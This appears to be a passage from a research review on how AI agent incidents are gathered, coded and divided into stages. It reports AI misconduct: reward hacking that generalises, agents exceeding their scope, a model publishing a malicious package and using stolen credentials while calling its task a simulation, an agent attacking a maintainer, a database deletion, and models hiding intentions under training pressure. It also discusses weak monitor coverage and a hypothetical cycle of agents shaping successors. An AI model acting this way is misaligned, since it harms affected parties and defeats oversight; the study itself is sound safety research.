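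Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model afterwards spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view under challenge, and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, the four training runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The gap is large for so few training runs, although the documents had already caused some misconduct before the model learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. The result suggests that the attitudes a model professes are not a reliable guide to the stage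 it has reached.

Learning one exploit can also lead a model to use others, but this is a separate transition from the spread to wider misconduct, and a model may make one without the other. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests in which models trained on some exploits could use others they had not been trained on. GPT-OSS models did so more often after training whether or not the researchers asked them to cheat, whereas Qwen models did so only when asked. Yet the largest GPT-OSS model in Golechha and colleagues' tests showed hardly any increase in wider misconduct after learning to cheat from hints in its instructions.

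In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a longer sequence. A model first exaggerates superficial features that earn high scores, such as length or flattery. It then fabricates reasoning that the scorer cannot tell from real reasoning, later exploits the scorer's own biases, and finally tampers with the tests or tools around it. They argue that growing capability and stronger training pressure drive this escalation. The four levels are useful for sorting exploits by target, but the examples come from different models in different settings, so they don't establish that a single model moves through the levels in order. To test the order, researchers would have to save copies of the same model throughout its training and record when each kind of exploit first appeared.

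The only direct test of whether order matters uses much simpler systems. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. They trained 12 agents on one target each, and made 96 more by training copies of those agents on a further target. They put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Agents still preferred features of their first target even when later training had not rewarded those features. If the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of such targets could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

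These results suggest that a developer cannot predict the effect of a training stage without knowing what came before it. They also give a reason to intervene early, since a preference can outlast the training that produced it. It is uncertain whether language models behave similarly. The maze agents learned from images and had no prior knowledge of the world, whereas a language model already associates cheating with bad character before reinforcement learning begins.

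### Conversations that turn harmful

A chatbot usually stays the same during a conversation, but the text it responds to grows. It produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a harmful reply becomes part of the input for the next one. This is a reason to expect harmful replies to persist, but not necessarily to become more severe.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, propose a formula for when a language model's replies turn harmful. The model represents text internally as vectors, or long lists of numbers. The formula uses three average vectors: C for the conversation so far, B for sample desirable phrases, and D for sample undesirable ones. The dot product of two vectors measures how much they overlap, and it also grows with their length. If C·(D − B) is positive, the conversation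 overlaps more with the undesirable phrases, and the model's next sentence will probably be undesirable.

If C·(D − B) is negative, the model starts well, and what happens next depends on B and D. Each desirable sentence makes the conversation more like B. Usually this makes further desirable sentences more likely. But D can be long enough for B to overlap more with D than with itself, and then each good sentence brings the model nearer to a bad one. For that case, Johnson and Huo estimate the number of sentences before the change as

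n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B)).

They tested the formula on seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, using three loaded questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". In 19 of 21 cases, it correctly predicted whether the undesirable content would come immediately or later, where guessing would get about half right. This is a good result for a formula not tuned to each model. However, the 21 cases use the same three questions, and commercial chatbots are generally much larger and have extensive safety training.

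Johnson and Huo's evidence on real conversations comes from a Stanford collection of chat logs, which contains 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations held by 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used the Stanford researchers' labels on individual messages to examine what preceded an undesirable reply. The strongest predictor was the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (a ratio above 1 means the outcome becomes more likely as the predictor rises). An undesirable message from the user immediately beforehand had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.04.

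Johnson and Huo then measured how closely the undesirable replies cluster, using the correlation between the label of one reply and the label of the next (the lag-1 autocorrelation). This would be 1 if every reply had the same label as the one before it and about 0 if neighbouring replies were unrelated. In the logs it was 0.090. To estimate the value expected by chance, they shuffled the labels within each conversation 100 times and got an average of −0.067. This average is below zero because each conversation has a fixed number of undesirable replies, so placing one in a given position leaves fewer for the positions next to it. The real value is about 37 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

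The figure of 37 shows that the clustering is almost certainly not due to chance, but it does not measure how strong the clustering is, and a correlation of 0.09 is small. Because the shuffling kept each label within its own conversation, it also rules out the explanation that some conversations are worse than others. It does not rule out that the user brought up a dangerous subject, kept to it for twenty messages and then moved on. The undesirable replies would then cluster even if the chatbot reacted to each message in isolation.

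Johnson and Huo argue that the ranking of their three predictors rules out both this explanation and the idea that models simply degrade gradually in long conversations. The finding about length does count against gradual degradation, but the ranking is weaker evidence because the size of an odds ratio depends on its predictor's unit of measurement. The regression also does not test the formula, because it uses labels on messages and not the vectors inside the chatbots. For a stage-based account, the logs support a change of state that tends to persist but give little support to a steady climb. Because everyone in the sample had reported harm, the logs cannot show how often similar conversations turn out well.

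Testers can also produce the escalation themselves. For *Killer Apps* (2026), which Johnson and Huo use as further evidence, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as users planning violent attacks and questioned ten chatbots. The questions escalated in four stages, and the group analysed 720 responses. Johnson and Huo report that eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. The rate of harmful responses was 100 per cent for Perplexity, 97 per cent for Meta AI and 31 per cent for Claude, which also discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses.

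The differences between companies show that escalation doesn't always succeed, but they aren't evidence that chatbots drift, because the testers set the order of the stages. A chatbot that answers the last question badly might have done so even without the earlier ones. Testers could check this by asking some chatbots only the final question. An early warning also works differently here than in an agent's run, because the first three questions reveal what the user intends and give a chatbot that takes them into account more reason to refuse the fourth.

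### Organisations that get used to danger

The oldest of these accounts comes from the British sociologist Barry Turner, who studied official inquiries into disasters in the 1970s and divided how disasters develop into stages. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and accepted precautions against them. During an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people don't notice them or don't understand what they mean. Then a precipitating event exposes the problem, the disaster unfolds, and afterwards people revise their beliefs. The incubation period may last for years, and the disaster can still be prevented during this stage.

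The American sociologist Diane Vaughan used the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to explain how people can see warnings and still not act. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had recorded erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion looked more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The night before the disaster, engineers argued against launching in the cold and were overruled. In this process, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, the rule itself changes, so nobody has to be reckless or knowingly break a rule.

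The safety researcher Sidney Dekker described a similar process as drift. Organisations under competitive pressure adapt in small steps that each seem reasonable compared with the last, and so move towards the limit of safe operation. This account is harder to test than one that describes an agent's run. An observer must find a written standard, an exception to it, a period without harm, and a later document that treats the exception as normal. Without the later document, the observer cannot rule out that the organisation simply learned that its first standard was too strict.

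Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply these ideas to AI companies. They draw four mechanisms from the literature and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and moves the burden of proof onto those who urge caution.
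- False assurance from past success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from those who could act on it, simply because work and reporting lines are divided. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling anomalies informally, so reports of them did not reach the people who could have changed the procedures.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the American regulator's behalf.

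For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues point to competition among a few developers, the use of test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and safety teams whose findings may not reach decision-makers. Companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety evaluations. Barkett and colleagues mainly conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because the drift happens through the procedures themselves. They recommend that safety staff have the authority to halt a release independently of the managers under pressure to ship, and that companies require new evidence of safety for each model, regardless of how the last release went.

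The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion fit structural secrecy better than normalisation, because the leaders of the response did not know about the message board and so had not come to accept it. Barkett and colleagues say their cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it examined, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They take this as a sign that the dynamics are built into organisations that manage risk under competition. Dynamics this common are a poor warning sign by themselves, since most organisations in those industries have no disaster in any given year. A more useful warning would be a change within one company, such as a growing number of exceptions to its own rules.

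### Misaligned agents that build their successors

AI companies increasingly use their agents to develop new models, and this could link the training sequence to the organisational one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026), describes a "misalignment cycle". A company unknowingly gives an agent with unintended goals a role in its research. The agent influences the training of the next model to give it similar goals, or interferes with the tests that would reveal them. The company then gives the more capable successor a larger role, and the cycle repeats.

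The oversight that might break the cycle is limited. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. Those 50 are at most about one in a million of all records of the agents' work. The monitors that choose them are also AI systems, so they could miss a fault they share with the agents.

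The cycle remains hypothetical, and the diagram of it is labelled as illustrative. Each turn requires the agent to have goals it would want to pass on, the access to do so, and a way to avoid detection. The training experiments described above show only part of this, because a model that has learned to cheat on programming tests does not necessarily try to shape its successors. A developer could test for the first turn of the cycle by training two versions of a successor, one with the agent's contributions and one without, and comparing their behaviour.

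### The objection that accidents are not chains of events

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) to explaining accidents by sequences of events at all.

1. An event-chain model explains an accident by events that led to one another, and recommends preventing one of them.
2. The analyst decides where the chain begins and which events belong to it, so two analysts can find different causes in the same accident.
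3. Harm can occur when every component works as its designers intended, because the components interact badly. There is then no failed component for the chain to identify.
4. Controls often weaken long before an accident. People become complacent while nothing goes wrong, and their understanding of a changing system goes out of date.
5. A system with weak controls has many vulnerabilities, and sooner or later some event will expose them. Preventing one triggering event leaves the rest.
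6. Investigators should therefore ask why the controls and the feedback failed to keep the system within safe limits, and should repair those.

The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates her point about where chains begin, because an analyst who starts the chain with an impossible task will suggest a different remedy from one who starts it with OpenAI's decision to resume testing. It also illustrates her point about triggers, because agents rebuilt the message board after it was wiped.

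Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a team of engineers, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has its own model of how the process works, which can be wrong. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use this approach to analyse AI systems under human control. They ask how each command could become unsafe. People might fail to give it, give it when it is not needed, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or not long enough.

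Operators may fail to give the command to shut down an AI system because they have come to depend on it and are unwilling to switch it off, because it acts faster than people can respond, or because its good behaviour in testing misled them about its goals. These causes have no order, and several may be present at once. Barrett and colleagues deliberately work backwards from the hazard to its causes, because working forwards encourages the assumption that a cause must come earlier in time. A system running with goals its operators did not intend is in a hazardous state from the start, even if no event marks the beginning of the danger. Their worked example, an agent that helps an intelligence agency find bomb threats in chat messages, is hypothetical. They also leave out systems in which several agents interact, which is a serious omission given what happened at Hugging Face.

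Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examine a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstruct from published documents. They decided against estimating the probability of each step towards a loss of control. Cyberattack analysts can do this because they have an agreed list of steps and decades of data. For loss of control there is no agreed list, no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. They also rejected event trees, which branch out from an initial event, because a gradual loss of control may not have one.

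They used three methods instead. They first checked whether the published safety rules were complete, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the rules name someone who can widen an agent's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. They then looked for commands that could be unsafe, such as an order to stop an agent that arrives after the damage. Lastly, they looked for ways in which controls could weaken although everyone was doing their normal work, and found four:

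- Several controls loosen together, because the same pressures act on all of them. Staff add exceptions to the rules and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the amount of code for each reviewer to check grows.
- A more capable model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still adjusted to its predecessor.
- Code written by agents gradually becomes the standard against which people and tests judge new code, so an agent's mistakes become part of the standard.
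- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

When agents' own code replaces the old standard, the process resembles the misalignment cycle, but it doesn't require any agent to have unintended goals. A monitor looking for an agent's first out-of-scope action would find nothing, since every change could have passed an ordinary review. This is the strongest case for Leveson's position, because a sequence built from incidents would have no harmful act to end with.

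Someone who defends stages can reply that Leveson's criticism applies mainly to accounts that claim each step caused the next. An account can claim that a step raises the risk of harm without claiming this. If researchers define the stages before they examine the cases, the starting point is not left to the investigator's taste. They may choose a poor starting point, but others can then show that it predicts nothing. The control-based approach also describes sequences, such as a quiet period that makes people complacent, then a weakening of controls, then a triggering event. Turner proposed much the same order, and an observer could date each part of it.

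The defender can also question whether a control-based explanation can be tested, since after almost any accident an investigator can find a control that should have worked better. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would produce different hazards from the same documents, and they had no internal data to confirm that their four patterns occur. They do suggest measurements that could test the patterns, including the number and age of exceptions to security rules, the delay between an alert and a response, and the amount of agents' code per human reviewer. Finding that these figures worsened before incidents and stayed stable elsewhere would support the control-based account, and finding otherwise would count against it.

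Replies of this kind do not address Leveson's point about triggers. Blocking a stage identified from past incidents may displace the agent to another route. Stopping the run at that stage leaves the agent no other route, but the stop has to come in time. Carlucci and colleagues found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in published accounts of AI companies' safeguards, and question whether that is short enough given how fast agents act.

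## How incidents are gathered and coded into stages

The reply to Leveson about arbitrary starting points works only if researchers define their stages before they examine the cases. This is hard because they usually work from incidents that other people have selected and described. They have to choose sources, decide what counts as one incident, write rules for labelling the incidents, apply the rules twice and rate the evidence before they can name stages with any confidence. Each of these decisions affects which stages they find.

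### Choosing the sources

Lemieux and Abouzeid looked for incidents that became public between February and September 2026 and could be checked against a primary source, such as a developer's disclosure, a government report or a victim's own account. They used press reports only as corroboration and left out cases where a person directed the misuse. This gave them fairly detailed records, but of only 18 incidents, which they chose by their own judgement.

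Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched much more widely, across 17 kinds of source including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates, and after merging duplicates they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation from it, and excluded another 52 leads because they could not find such support. They declare a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

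News coverage is skewed towards incidents that are novel, emotive or deadly, so Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used posts by users on X instead. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or operator does not share. They collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and contained a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. One language model discarded nearly 95 per cent as irrelevant, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

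METR's much smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 cases in June 2026 in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. Companies supplied two of them anonymously. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. Nearly half the catalogue therefore depends on what one company chose to disclose, and every collection is similarly limited by what gets disclosed or selected.

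| Collection | Size | Main sources | Who applied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemieux and Abouzeid | 18 incidents | Primary documents | Two people, working independently |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records | 17 kinds of public source | One person, then a reviewer who saw the labels |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 incidents | Posts on X | A language model, compared with two people on 52 posts |
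| METR | 44 incidents | Its own tests and developers' reports | A language model, for scores within each tier of severity |

The larger collections are not necessarily better for finding stages. A screenshot on X may show the moment of misconduct and little of what led to it. In 390 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, the source does not mention whether any control held. Lemieux and Abouzeid's account ends in containment or harm, so an investigator could not code containment for those records. No record in the registry describes the access that an agent's tools gave it, so the registry cannot be used to test whether agents go out of scope more often when illegitimate means are available.

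### Deciding what counts as an incident

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains in detail. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, SI stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order now requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

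A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system.

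The word "uninstructed" is hard for coders to apply. The agencies use it for actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. An action counts as instructed if the agent obeyed commands that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection) or responded to a hidden trigger that someone planted in the model. Coders therefore have to know something about the cause before they can decide whether a case belongs in the collection, and the cause is usually the least well-established part of the record. A definition based only on whether the operator had permitted the action avoids this problem.

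In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition leaves out harm that matters just as much to its victims. That is a fair complaint about a guide to incident response, but the exclusion makes more sense for a stage-based account, because a sequence that starts with an attacker's instruction probably differs from one that starts with a blocked task.

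Researchers must then decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one documented departure from a specified rule by one agent or one coordinated group, and they do not count repetitions of the same departure. Their total of 18 is still hard to reproduce. Their evidence table has 16 rows, one covering four incidents and another covering three, which gives 21 if each of the other rows is a single incident. They refer readers to a supplementary inventory that gives every incident an identifier and reconciles the figures.

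They also warn that related incidents are not independent replications. Anthropic's four cases, for example, took place in exercises that one partner company had built with the same set-up mistake, so a step found in all four is closer to one observation than to four.

Kumar and colleagues count records, each of which can be an event, a campaign, a security advisory or a newly discovered vulnerability. A campaign gets one record however many people it affects. A vulnerability that researchers report before anyone exploits it has no run to divide into stages. Of the 487 records, 285 are disclosures or research demonstrations of this general kind. Only 82 describe an agent that acted and went wrong without any adversary, the kind of case most stage-based accounts describe. Differences in counting help explain how the Mitiga executive could report both roughly 30 disclosures from four companies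 between July and October 2026 and, by his own tally, more than 80 cases.

### Writing the coding rules

A coding rule specifies what evidence puts a case under a label and what to do when the source lacks that information. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, record realised harm only when a real party suffered a consequence. They record it for a coding agent from the company Replit, which reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing. Nobody documented harm to a customer from an email that researchers crafted to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, so Kumar and colleagues do not record realised harm in that case, although the researchers call it a "real-world exploit" in their paper.

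Some cases remain doubtful under any rule. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which people could reasonably disagree about whether the agent itself had acted. Of the records in which they concluded that it had, 33 per cent involved realised harm. Reassigning the disputed records to make that share as low and then as high as possible gave a range of 27 to 42 per cent. Stage coders could run a similar check by assigning each doubtful case first to one stage and then to another, and reporting whether the sequence of stages still holds.

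Lemieux and Abouzeid require coders to name the rule that an agent broke and whose rule it was. They then code authorisation, visibility, scope, concealment, the location of the harm, and whether a responsible human could have overruled the action at the time. Separating these questions prevents errors such as assuming that a visible action was authorised. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, some agents publicly invited other agents to collaborate, in messages that were visible to everyone but unauthorised. If the source does not report how the developer judged a behaviour, Lemieux and Abouzeid code the judgement as unknown rather than as acceptance.

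METR uses two scales, overreach and deception, each with four tiers. The tiers depend on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent, from routine checks to an active investigation. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs. The scales record how far an agent went but not the order of its actions. An agent that hides its plan before overstepping could therefore receive the same two scores as one that lies about overstepping afterwards, though a monitor would need to look for the deception at different times.

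The older system in the AI Incident Database also does not record a sequence of stages. Kumar and colleagues describe it as an optional set of labels from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. The labels separate actual from potential harm and include a judgement of how autonomous the AI system was. A reader could use them to find similar cases.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues' scale combines several judgements in one number. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and an innocent explanation must be less plausible. But a post can also be limited to 5 because the evidence is partial, the behaviour was minor, or the account is not fully credible. They prompted the model to assume a mundane error when in doubt, which should reduce false alarms. It would also discard early steps, since a search for another route usually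 looks mundane until something worse follows.

### Coding the cases twice

Two people who code the same cases separately can find out whether their rules are clear. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, however, if a label is rare. Suppose each coder marks 2 of 18 incidents as covert but they choose different ones. They agree on 14 incidents, or 78 per cent, without ever agreeing that an incident was covert. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

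κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by assigning the same number of each label at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_e is (2/18)² + (16/18)², or about 0.80, so kappa is −0.125, slightly worse than chance.

Lemieux and Abouzeid each coded every incident independently and recorded their decisions before settling disagreements, which is the right procedure. Their article does not report how often they agreed, so readers cannot tell which labels were difficult. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a second person checked every record but could see the existing labels. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this check can catch mistakes but does not measure agreement, and they report no kappa.

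Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that two experts who scored 52 posts agreed with a kappa of 0.70, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. This version of kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size. The team then compared nine language models with the experts' consensus, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.77. They describe this as exceeding agreement between humans, but the comparison is uneven because the consensus was usually the average of two scores, which is steadier than either person's score alone and so easier to agree with.

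The small test also matters because most of the incidents only just qualified. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, so a score one point lower would have excluded any of them. Scoring them again with the same model would not help much. Each model's scores were very consistent when the researchers ran it three times, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

METR uses Claude Opus 4.7 to score incidents within each tier, and seven of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's report on that model. Nothing suggests that the model favours itself, but a human check of those seven would take little work.

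### Rating the evidence

Lemieux and Abouzeid separately rate their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and their confidence that the stated reason for them is correct. Confidence that an agent acted is high in 13 of the 16 rows of their table. Confidence in the stated reason is high in only one row, which covers an economic experiment where pricing agents reached high prices without any agreement. It is low in eight rows, including the row on the agent that used a leaked key and invented county earnings figures.

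The two ratings affect a stage-based account differently. An investigator who trusts the log can establish that the agent searched for keys after the failed retrieval. The low rating applies to the further claim that the failure caused the search.

Collections of incidents can disagree sharply about the same case. In February 2026 an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored the incident 8 out of 9, the highest in their collection, and noted that the agent's owner later published its instructions, which did not ask for such behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated it as their only incident with low confidence that an agent acted autonomously, because the owner was anonymous and came forward only later. The post looks like strong evidence of scheming if the owner told the truth,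 and any stage-based account that includes it depends on that assumption.

More complete records would settle some of these questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into three groups. System factors, such as training that rewards the wrong behaviour, arise in development. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The paper treats these causes as hypotheses for an investigator to test with activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Public databases rarely hold any of this material, partly because companies consider it sensitive.

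One of their examples shows why a log of the agent's actions is not enough. A programming agent may fail to fix a fault because the software around the model did not pass on all the error messages, but from its actions alone it would seem to have ignored the errors. Similarly, to code a route as blocked, an investigator needs to know what the website or tool returned to the agent and whether the agent saw it.

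Investigators also need evidence that the agent could not have altered. The Mitiga executive recommends using logs from the system that the agent contacted, and treating the agent's account of itself only as a claim. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a short standard record for incidents and near-misses. It would cover the original task and tools, the action that exceeded them, the evidence for classifying it that way, how it was detected and contained, its effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. The record would separate observed behaviour from theories about the agent's intent.

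Preserving such records is important because an investigator may not be able to recreate the event. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance asks operators to define each agent's security boundaries and permitted actions. This would also make future incidents easier to code, because a coder could compare an action with a written limit instead of inferring the limit afterwards.

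### Anthropic's changed explanation and the limits of reasoning traces

Anthropic's four incidents show how an explanation can change while the facts stay the same. Its Claude models were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products were off. In each incident, a single agent worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

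In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning trace, the agent repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's first report, on 30 July 2026, covered three of the incidents, and a later review found a fourth that the first scan had missed. As Lemieux and Abouzeid recount, the company at first mainly blamed the test set-up, partly because of such statements, but in its assessment of 9 September it judged that the models' reasoning was biased. It did not change its view of which models had acted or what they had done.

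A model may write "this is a simulation" for several reasons. Its instructions may have misled it, so that it acted on a false belief. It may have been going to continue anyway and written the phrase as a justification. Or it may have written the phrase out of habit, because training and testing environments often are simulations. All three would leave the same sentence in the trace, so researchers cannot tell them apart by reading it more carefully. They have to change something, such as the evidence that the target is real, and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did when it reran the incidents.

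Differences between the models already made the innocent explanation less convincing. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company in its trace but treated being able to reach the company's systems as permission. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that a company was real. All four incidents involved the open connection and the misleading instructions, so these cannot fully explain why one model stopped and others did not.

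A model's answers also depend on who it has been told will read them. In follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite a training experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising models for "bad thoughts" led them to hide their intentions and continue to misbehave. A developer that trains its models this way could therefore see fewer suspicious traces even if misconduct has not fallen.

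Lemieux and Abouzeid treat traces as accounts, the sociological term for the explanations people give of their conduct. Traces can still be useful. Criminologists have long argued that offenders excuse an act to themselves before committing it, but they usually hear the excuses only afterwards. An agent's trace comes before the act, so researchers can test whether runs in which the agent writes an excuse are more likely to go out of scope, even if the excuse has no influence on the action. Such a finding would support treating excuses as a warning sign, but would not show what causes the action.

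Defining stages by what the agent received and did next is safer than defining them by what it concluded. For example, coders can check "the agent received a reply from a real company's server and continued" against network records, even if the model writes no reasoning trace. Coding "the agent concluded that it was in a simulation" requires a trace.

### Naming the stages

Once researchers have dated and labelled events, they can look for an order that recurs. They also know how each incident ended, so they risk hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. The note that an OpenAI agent left on a package server on 12 May 2026, asking for a missing file, now looks like a first step towards the Hugging Face intrusion, but someone who read it that day would have seen only that request.

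Long records make it easier to find events that seem to fit the stages, because there are more sequences to choose from. An investigator can pick four events in chronological order from a log of only 30 in 27,405 ways. An agent that works for 34 hours produces far more events, many of them failed commands followed by a different attempt. If the definition of a blocked route is loose enough to include these, nearly every long run will seem to contain the sequence, including runs that end well.

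Prior theory affects which events a coder notices. Someone looking for Merton's sequence will see a blocked goal in the county earnings case, and someone looking for reward hacking will see an agent that invented figures to earn a better score. Lemieux and Abouzeid guarded against this by testing 11 families of theory and allowing that some might fail. They found that theories based on poor self-control transfer badly, because they predict impulsiveness and the agents persisted for hours or days. They also compared their preferred theories with technical explanations and found the record consistent with both each time. However, they set out their own account of innovation and containment before presenting the incidents, and they applied it themselves. A stricter test would have the incidents coded by people who did not know the theory.

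Ordered categories can also give a false appearance of steps. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the share of records with realised harm rises with the autonomy of the system, from 8 per cent for both assistants and agents that need approval to 24 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. Most of this apparent rise comes from how the events became public. Most records of assistants come from researchers reporting a weakness before it did damage, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents come from attacks or failures in use. Among failures without an adversary, harm occurred in all four cases involving assistants and in 13 of 16 involving fully autonomous agents.

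The best protection against hindsight bias is to hide from the coders which runs ended in harm. Someone else would cut each log at a fixed point, such as the first failed attempt at the task, and remove names and dates. The coders would then label the steps up to that point. The same rule has to apply to every run, because if the cut came just before the harmful act in some runs and at random in others, coders could infer the outcome from its position.

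Published reports are poorly suited to coding stages without knowledge of the outcome, even with the ending removed, because their writers already knew what had happened and tend to leave out events that led nowhere. Coders also need runs in which the agent stayed within its limits. Some cases in Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection ended without harm, but all were included because someone had observed and disclosed a departure from the rules. The UK AI Security Institute's test would be a better source, since 112 of its 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action. Coders could use its logs to mark blocked routes and searches for substitutes in all 122 runs before learning which ten had gone out of scope.

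## Why failures alone cannot show what leads to failure

Coders can guard against hindsight as carefully as they like and still learn nothing about risk if every case in front of them ended badly. An investigator who has only failures might argue as follows:

1. These are all the harmful cases that anyone could find.
2. Every one of them passed through stage X.
3. Therefore stage X leads to harm, or at least warns of it.

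The conclusion depends on the unstated premise that harmless runs pass through X less often. Nobody can check that premise in a collection without harmless runs. Methodologists call this way of choosing cases selection on the outcome, because the investigator picks cases that ended in the result to be explained.

Bayes' rule, which relates a conditional probability to its reverse, makes the gap explicit. With H for harm and S for the stage, as before:

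P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

Researchers can estimate P(S | H), the share of harmful runs that reached the stage, from a collection of failures. They cannot use the same collection to estimate P(H), the share of all runs that end in harm, or P(S | not H), the share of harmless runs that reached the stage.

### Twenty failures in a thousand runs

Suppose an operator runs an agent 1,000 times and 20 runs end in harm. In all 20, the agent hit a block in its task and then tried an out-of-scope action. In 400 of the 980 harmless runs, the agent also hit a block, and in 30 of those 400 it also tried an out-of-scope action. In the other 580, neither happened.

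| Runs | Harm | No harm | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
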